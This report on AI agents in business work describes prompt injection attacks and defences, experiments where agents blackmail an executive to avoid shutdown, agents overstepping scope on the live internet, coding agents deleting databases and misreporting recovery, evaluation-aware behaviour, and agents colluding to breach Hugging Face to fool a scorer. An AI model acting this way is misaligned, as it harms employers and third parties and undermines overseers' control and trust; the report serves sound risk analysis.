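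### How a document becomes a command

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where each part comes from, but they are tokens too, so the model cannot distinguish instructions from document text with certainty.

Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally firm separation between instructions and other text. Playtech's Romanian article *Prompt injection în companie* relays a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can create false confidence in filters.

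An attack may contain no suspicious phrases for a filter to catch. Playtech describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that compares suppliers' offers. One supplier writes in its offer that a compatibility check requires the buyer's existing contracts, so the agent collects them. The request looks like part of the job, and its only flaw is that a supplier has no authority to make it.

The false invoice in the $80,000 example could work the same way. Its message would present the change of bank account as a step the agent must complete before processing the invoice. The model would request an update to the supplier's record, and the scaffold would make the change after checking only that the agent has permission. The agent would then report that it had processed the invoice, and its manager would see nothing unusual.

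The security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on Salesforce's Einstein agent in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. Zenity planted records in a customer database that the agent could read. When a sales representative asked an ordinary question about recent cases, the agent read the records and replaced every customer's email address with one at a domain the attacker controlled. Salesforce had fixed the flaw the month before.

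### What attackers achieved in competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to break a policy. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. On average, attacks through outside material, the kind an invoice agent mostly faces, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests to the agent. Both averages are higher than 3.4%, so they must be calculated on a different basis, but the difference between them is still informative.

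*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which attackers usually had to make an agent carry out a harmful action and then give its user an answer that did not reveal it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent sorting email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

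Each attacker controlled a fixed part of one email, file, web page or similar source. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know. But they could not send a follow-up after the agent responded. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

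Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results. Agents that used business tools, as a payables agent does, were more vulnerable on average than coding agents (4.8% versus 2.5%).

Successful attacks were also easy to reuse. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where the attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

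### Defences that fail when attackers adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. For most of the defences, the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

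The researchers used several methods, including software that wrote candidate texts, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. They gave the software ample computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defence. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. When the two were compared directly on selected scenarios, the people collectively succeeded every time and the software succeeded 69% of the time.

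One defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the agent keeps following it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences of this kind, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. A typical successful attack presented the harmful action as something the agent had to do before it could fulfil the request. Repeating the request did not help, because the agent treated the harmful action as part of fulfilling it.

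Training a model to resist injection did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, up from 2% for earlier attacks. They also beat three of four separate detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71%. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

These results may exaggerate the danger from a fraudster who can send a firm only a few emails before somebody notices. But if the firm uses a commercial agent, the fraudster may be able to buy the same product and practise on it. Adaptive tests of defences for agents that use the web are still limited in scope, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), published in November. In that paper's own tests, the attacker can alter a pop-up or a web page and try up to ten rounds of changes against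 the defended agent.

### Success rates in the 2026 system cards

AI companies now publish some prompt injection results in system cards, the technical documents released with new models. The news site VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and later covered Opus 4.8. The figure for Fable 5 comes from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for several companies' models on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser result.

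| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating software on a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating software on a screen | Up to 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
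| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan's test | Up to 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan's test | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | Not stated; 129 scenarios | 0% |

The choice of model matters, since an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. The setting and the strength of the attack matter too. Attacks on coding never worked against Opus 4.6 but worked 7.03% of the time against its successor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic is more likely to have made the test harder than to have released a much worse model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern as the 2025 competition, with low failure rates against direct attacks and higher ones against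 attacks through tools and outside content.

The 0% result in the browser is impressive, but 129 scenarios are a small sample of the web. If they were a random sample, as many as 2.3% of all situations could still be vulnerable (at 95% confidence), and real attackers look for the vulnerable ones instead of choosing at random. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Both companies have released newer models since these tests, so the exact rates are somewhat dated.

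### Why a low rate can still matter

If each malicious message has the same chance *p* of success and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each malicious message has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, 1,000 of them give a 63% chance of at least one success. If an agent reads 500 invoices a day and one in every thousand is an attack, it would take about five and a half years to receive 1,000 attacks. A hundred such firms using the same agent would together receive that many in 20 days.

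Measured rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in another Gray Swan test. If attempts were independent, the chance of success would be 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, the formula predicts 3% within 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%.

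The formula overestimates the risk here, probably because some situations are much more vulnerable than others. In an extreme case, an average rate of 0.1% could mean that one firm in a thousand has an agent that falls for every attack, while the other firms' agents never do. An attacker who sent 1,000 messages to one firm would have only a 0.1% chance of success. If the attacker sent one message to each of 1,000 firms, the chance of at least one success would still be 63%. A low average rate can therefore protect most firms while criminals still make money.

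Learning by attackers has the opposite effect. An attacker who sees why a message failed can improve the next one, so *p* rises with practice and the formula underestimates the risk. A firm can also learn, for example by blocking a sender after the first suspicious invoice. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants as a group neither ran out of working attacks nor got steadily better at finding them.

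### EchoLeak and the Drift thefts

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. An outsider could use the flaw to take confidential data from a company by sending a single email, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the fix in May and that Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

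Copilot searches a user's mail and files for material that might help answer a question, so an outsider's email could end up in the same model input as confidential documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how the attack combined several tricks, including ways to get past Microsoft's injection detector and link removal.

EchoLeak let data leave through a web address. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that in such attacks, the injected text tells the AI to find private information and add it to the address of a link. Whoever runs the server at that address can then read the information in the server's log. The user usually has to click the link, but software that automatically loads an image from such an address sends the same information without a click. EchoLeak is a confirmed weakness, but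 The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* found no evidence that criminals had used it.

Attackers stole data through Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, without needing to mislead the AI. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce records. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that between 8 and 18 August 2025, the attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from those records. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

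Some of the stolen credentials were refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access without anyone signing in again. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that the attackers also targeted tokens for Drift's other connections, including email. Google advised customers to treat every token for those connections as compromised.

A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented this theft, and the attackers could have attacked a product without AI in the same way. AI employees make such thefts more valuable because an agent that does a whole job needs connections to many systems. One break-in at a supplier that runs agents for hundreds of firms can expose all of those firms' connections at once.

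### Confirmed cases in 2026

An attacker can also change an agent's instructions directly. In early 2026, the security company Codewall found such a weakness in Lilli, an internal AI platform that more than 43,000 McKinsey employees use. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, Codewall's own AI agent used SQL injection to get into Lilli's database, which included its system prompts, the standing instructions that control how it behaves. An intruder could have rewritten them and altered the advice that thousands of consultants received.

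McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of learning about them on 1 March. It said an outside investigation found no evidence that Codewall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Codewall sells security testing, so it had a reason to make the case sound dramatic. Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst, thought Codewall had probably found a serious flaw but overstated what it had demonstrated.

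Criminals did more damage through the tools that programmers use. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two waves of self-spreading malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, in May and June 2026. The first compromised more than 170 software packages. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had compromised two employees' devices and stolen a limited number of credentials. The second wave added backdoors to 32 Red Hat packages, and GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft code repositories.

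The malware exploited configuration files for AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. An assistant loads these files when it starts work on a project, so a malicious file could let the malware run each time. The malware also exploited ordinary development systems, and it is unclear how many infections depended on an AI assistant.

Public cases may undercount injection attacks on companies. If a firm loses money because its agent followed a false invoice, the log shows authorised actions, so the firm may blame a clerical error. In the Lilli and malware cases, by contrast, investigators could find a faulty database query or a malicious file.

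### The combination to avoid

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an AI system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to tell the system what to take and where to send it. The rule for designers is to leave out at least one of the three. This rule is attractive because it does not depend on how well the model resists injection, and even a good detector can fail against an adaptive attacker.

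The rule makes the invoice agent much less useful. Without private data, the agent can read an invoice but can't match it to an order. Without untrusted content, it can use only text that staff have already checked, though the firm bought the agent to save them that work. Without a way to send data out, it can't ask a supplier for a missing order number, so somebody has to read and send each message it drafts.

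Outgoing messages are probably the easiest capability for a payables team to give up, because most invoices need no correspondence. The firm also has to block less obvious ways for private data to leave. A web search can send it out in the search terms, and a shared document can reveal it to anyone with access. Zenity recommends "hard boundaries", technical limits that make an action impossible, such as blocking image addresses in Copilot, but adds that suppliers often relax these limits under competitive pressure because the limits make products less useful.

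The rule is also too narrow to prevent payment fraud. An agent can change a supplier's bank account details without sending any data out, and Zenity's attack on Salesforce's agent needed only untrusted content and permission to edit records. A firm therefore also needs an independent check, such as the telephone call to the supplier, before text from outsiders can trigger an important change.

A narrow agent can often do without one of the three parts of the combination. An AI employee in charge of accounts payable would need all three in an ordinary week, because it would have to read a supplier's complaint, look up the contract and reply. The firm can have a person approve the replies, which takes away some of the autonomy that made the agent an employee, or it can rely on the model to detect every attack.

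## Experiments on whether AI agents act against their employer

An AI agent can harm its employer even if nobody has attacked it. In experiments since 2025, agents have blackmailed a fictional executive, leaked confidential documents and, in a test that went wrong, targeted real people on the internet. Most of these experiments gave the agent an unusual motive or opportunity, and some ran without safeguards that ordinary customers have.

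### Error, overreach and action against the firm

If a payables agent causes a loss without being misled by an outsider, it may have made an error, such as paying an invoice twice because the supplier resent it under a new number.

The agent may instead have overreached, pursuing its assigned task in a way the firm had not allowed. For example, an agent that can't match an invoice to a delivery might find a warehouse employee's login in an old email and use it to record the delivery. The agent in Clinton's hacking example also overreached.

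Finally, the agent may have acted against the firm's interest, for example by threatening the finance manager to avoid being replaced. Its aim then conflicts with what the firm wants, whereas an agent that overreaches still has the aim the firm gave it.

The cause matters because each cause needs a different remedy. More capable models should make fewer errors, but they may also find more ways around obstacles, which could make overreach worse. Clear rules should help with overreach, but an agent that acts against the firm may knowingly break them.

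Developers now mostly test whether agents overstep their authority. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, for example, lists tests of whether its GPT-6.2 models bypass an explicit refusal, hide obstacles from users, exceed their permissions in realistic office work, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

### The blackmail experiment

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published in June, is the best-known experiment on whether AI agents act against their employer. It tested 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, the model handled email for a fictional company and had instructions to pursue a goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. The emails it read showed that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that he was having an affair.

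Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. When the agent faced replacement and its goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Models often wrote that blackmail was unethical or risky before they went ahead, so the behavior probably wasn't a simple error.

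In another scenario, the agent could leak confidential documents to an outsider whose aims matched its own. Every model did so at least some of the time.

The researchers also varied the motive. Models behaved harmfully when there was a conflict of goals, even without any threat of replacement. Some of that behaviour is arguably extreme overreach, since the agent was still pursuing a goal the company had given it. But models also resorted to blackmail when their replacement would have had the same goal, even though blackmail then did nothing to advance their assigned work. With neither a threat nor a conflict, they almost never resorted to blackmail.

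When Lynch and colleagues told the agents not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage, harmful behaviour became much less common but did not stop. The researchers said they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

Gomez (2025) repeated the blackmail scenario with ten models in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*. With no countermeasures, the models blackmailed Kyle in about 39% of runs, averaged across all models and conditions. Gomez then gave the agent somewhere to report its concern, with a guarantee that the company would pause the decision and have someone independent review it. The rate in this scenario fell to about 1%. A real firm using this measure would have to be willing to pause its decisions when an agent complains.

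These models are several generations old. The newer evidence comes mainly from tests of hacking ability, in which agents faced a difficult task but no threat to their position.

### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave agents a "capture the flag" challenge, in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs.

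| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions where other AI systems might read them. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but said that several came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

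The agents did this to complete the challenge, so it was overreach rather than an attempt to harm AISI. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example so far of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

AISI's choices contributed to the agents' overreach. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but had not told them to use it only for that. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because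 agents sometimes overreached even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Mythos 5 overreached in 9 of 43 runs (21%), but this is not a reliable estimate of how often it overreaches in such tasks, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Its behaviour may have made the same behaviour more likely in others. The same could happen in a company if a payables agent saved a workaround in shared notes and other agents adopted it.

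### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI then studied similar behaviour in a full simulation, where agents could not reach real targets. On 28 September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorised supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software to reach the people who rely on it. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

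By contrast, OpenAI's own system card for Astra describes the model as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In tests simulating browsing and office work, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls.

Both sets of results could be right. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is much better than Sol at hacking, so it could complete more attacks even if it attempted them no more often. Astra might also behave well in routine office work but badly when a hard security challenge makes hacking seem like the expected activity. The completion rates alone do not show how much of the difference comes from skill.

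Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in independent tests, Astra sometimes asked for permission, received no human approval and continued anyway. If a payables agent did this when changing bank details, an instruction to ask first would not protect the firm, but payment software that blocked unapproved changes would.

### What customers get instead

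AISI ran both tests with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. These filters detect and block dangerous requests or output, such as instructions for breaking into a system. AISI disables them to find out the most a model can do, and it stresses that the configurations it tested are not commercially available.

Ordinary customers should therefore see far fewer attacks of this kind. Anthropic, for example, limits Mythos 5.2 to organisations it approves and gives everyone else the more strictly filtered Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

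However, the classifiers limit what gets through without necessarily changing what the underlying model tends to try. They also look for particular kinds of danger. A filter trained to recognise hacking might well stop an agent that writes malicious code, but it is unlikely to stop one that marks an undelivered order as received, which looks like ordinary bookkeeping.

The blackmail experiment is also less reassuring to customers on this point because it used commercially available models. Its weakness is that the scenario was very different from ordinary work.

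### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

Lynch and colleagues tested an agent in a situation few employers would create: it had proof of an executive's affair on the afternoon it was due to be shut down. They deliberately closed off gentler options, so the agent had little choice except to accept replacement or do something harmful. They acknowledged that placing the important facts so close together may have made blackmail seem like the obvious next step. Language models are trained on many stories, and an affair that comes up just before a threat in a story usually matters to the plot.

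Gomez's result gives this objection considerable support. If most of the blackmail disappears once the agent has a proper way to object, the lack of one was a large part of the cause. In that case, the high rates are weak evidence of how agents behave when they can ask someone.

An artificial test can still show how an agent might fail, just as engineers test a bridge with loads it may never carry to learn how it fails. In this experiment, several widely used models, though trained to be helpful, sometimes resisted replacement and used personal information as leverage even when instructed not to. Real workplaces also remove options by accident, for example when the only person who can approve an exception is on holiday.

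The AISI incident answers part of the objection more directly. The maintainer was a real person, and nobody had written a dilemma for the agents or given them a secret about the maintainer. The agents' task was still unusual, because it was to break into a network, which nobody asks an accounts payable agent to do.

After the incidents, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests. The rating for Mythos 5.2 is also "low", and thezvi tentatively agrees with it. A catastrophe is much more severe than a costly mistake in a finance department, so an employer can learn little about everyday overreach from the rating.

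Anthropic has since published advice on designing better tests. It warns that seemingly minor design choices can change the results, and says a test should measure the behaviour developers want to prevent (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). By that standard, the blackmail scenario is a good test of whether an agent will ever coerce someone, though it is poorly suited to testing whether the agent will process invoices honestly.

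### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work, so a low rate of bad behaviour can be misleading too. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers grouped the runs by what the model wrote, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap.

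Help Net Security reports that the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 also measured the model's unstated suspicion that it was being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed records of automated behavioural tests, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. In 43% of the records, the score was 6 or more, which meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made.

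Awareness could have made a choice better, worse or merely different, so the 43% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 faked good behaviour that often. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

The card's most encouraging result shows why the effect matters. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could not be solved inside the sandbox, and Anthropic recorded how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. The table lists these rates alongside the test-awareness figures that cheema quotes.

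| Model | Used material from outside the sandbox | Test awareness shaped a choice, in separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Suspicion of being tested probably does not explain the improvement on its own. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same level of test awareness, yet Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox about six times as often. The comparison is imperfect because the two columns come from different tests, and a model may be more suspicious in one than in the other.

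A simple calculation shows how much suspicion could hide. Let *s* be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, *a* its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and *b* its rate when it does not. The measured rate is:

*m* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

If a model that suspects a test always behaves well, *a* is zero and *b* = *m* / (1 − *s*). With a measured misbehavior rate (*m*) of 3.1% and suspicion in 43% of scenarios (*s*), the model would misbehave in 5.4% of the scenarios it took to be real (*b*). If it suspected a test in 90% of scenarios, which is conceivable in a sandbox with such obvious weaknesses, *b* would be 31%.

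An outside experiment suggests that the effect on Fable 5.2 is real, at least in one setting. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Because peralice controlled which runs included the line, this is better evidence of cause than the comparison for Claude Opus 4. But the work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

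Other models have behaved worse when they recognised a test, possibly because they saw no reason to hold back in what they took to be a game. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* cites a 2026 Google DeepMind finding that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. In one case, apparently in a version of Anthropic's scenario, it reasoned that the "solution" was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle".

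OpenAI found something similar when it compared tests with real use. Models that often reason about how a test works respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference is partly due to what the models believe the test is measuring. A firm therefore can't correct a published rate of misbehavior simply by raising it, because the true rate may be lower for some models and tests.

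### From a test result to a workplace

A published rate answers a conditional question, which is how often a model misbehaves once it is in a particular situation. An employer also needs to know how often that situation will arise. If an agent does *N* tasks a year, a share *q* of them put it in such a situation, and it then misbehaves at rate *r*, the expected number of incidents is:

*N* × *q* × *r*

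A payables agent that handles 500 invoices a day would process 125,000 in a working year. If one invoice in 1,000 leaves it stuck with a forbidden route open, and it overreaches in 3.1% of those cases, the firm should expect about four incidents a year. If only one invoice in 100,000 does, the firm should expect one incident every 26 years. The test supplies only the 3.1% rate, *r*, which may not carry over from hacking challenges to bookkeeping.

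A firm can learn something about *q* from its own records by counting how often the agent gets stuck and checking what its account could reach each time. It can also reduce *q* by removing access the agent doesn't need and giving it someone to ask. To learn about *r*, the firm could run a trial that includes a few invoices with missing delivery records and see whether the agent reports the problem or invents a way around it. Those invoices should look like the firm's real ones, or the agent may recognise the trial.

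Published tests are more useful for choosing between models than for estimating *r*. OpenAI found that models that scored better on its test tended to behave better in production, even though the rates differed between the two. But the ranking may not hold for other kinds of work, as the conflicting results for Astra suggest. A firm that wants an agent for accounts payable should give more weight to tests of unauthorised transactions and excessive access than to tests of hacking.

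## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority

Only real incidents show whether the tempting situations that experiments create for agents also arise when nobody designs them. Since 2025, agents working for businesses have deleted live databases, and agents in AI companies' own tests have broken into other organisations' systems. In the most serious known case, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of these cases involved an outside attacker, unlike the Drift thefts.

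### Deleted databases

An early and widely reported case involved Replit's coding agent. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent had access to the live database and deleted it, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Lemkin described the incident on X. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

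PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar loss. Its founder, Jer Crane, said the company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and its backups with one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

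The agent was doing a routine task when it found that some credentials did not match. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, it then used an access token it had found elsewhere in the system. Nothing limited what the token could do, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports instead that PocketOS had given the agent a key to Railway. If so, the company had at least chosen to give it that access, whereas if the agent went looking for a token, it overreached before it deleted anything.

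When Crane's team asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test copy, and it listed the rules it had broken. Several news reports called this a confession, but a language model can write a convincing explanation of its behaviour afterwards whether or not it is true. The permissions are more informative, because they let a single token destroy both the data and the backups.

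Crane described the loss on X the next day. Some of his customers could not find the records of people arriving to collect cars. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that systems were offline for more than 30 hours. The Indian Express describes a partial restoration with significant gaps, but Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says PocketOS recovered its data after two days.

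Nobody clearly accepted responsibility. Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds protections, and he contacted lawyers. Others pointed out that user error could not be ruled out, and Geo News had no response from Anthropic.

A newer model made a similar mistake three months later. SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reported on 30 July that Claude Opus 5 had confused a live database with a test one and destroyed it. The agent reported the loss and said it was to blame. Backups restored only part of the data, and the article presents the case as a warning against giving an agent unlimited rights. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays an unconfirmed report that an agent with access to a production server erased a finished television season.

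### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI's technical report says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% are impossible.

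OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal service that could reach the internet. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, as AISI did in its tests. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they all used the same Artifactory service.

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem before the attack.

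| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note in Artifactory, asking other agents for a missing file | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed some of this activity at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Staff traced an alert to the test, but on-call responders advised that it need not stop |
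| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face users' credentials | No detection reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day |

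The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Those leaders fixed the weaknesses they had found and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

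The fullest account of what the agents did next is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. About 1,200 agents eventually used the same place as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some assigned jobs to others.

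About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One found working credentials that users had exposed online, and others found flaws in Hugging Face's systems that gave them deeper access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator access in under 13 hours.

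According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

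Many agents already had a way to work out their flags without solving the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They hoped that Hugging Face held the scorer's code or records of earlier attempts. METR used AI to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' records. The two motives often overlapped, but the scorer was the main one for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

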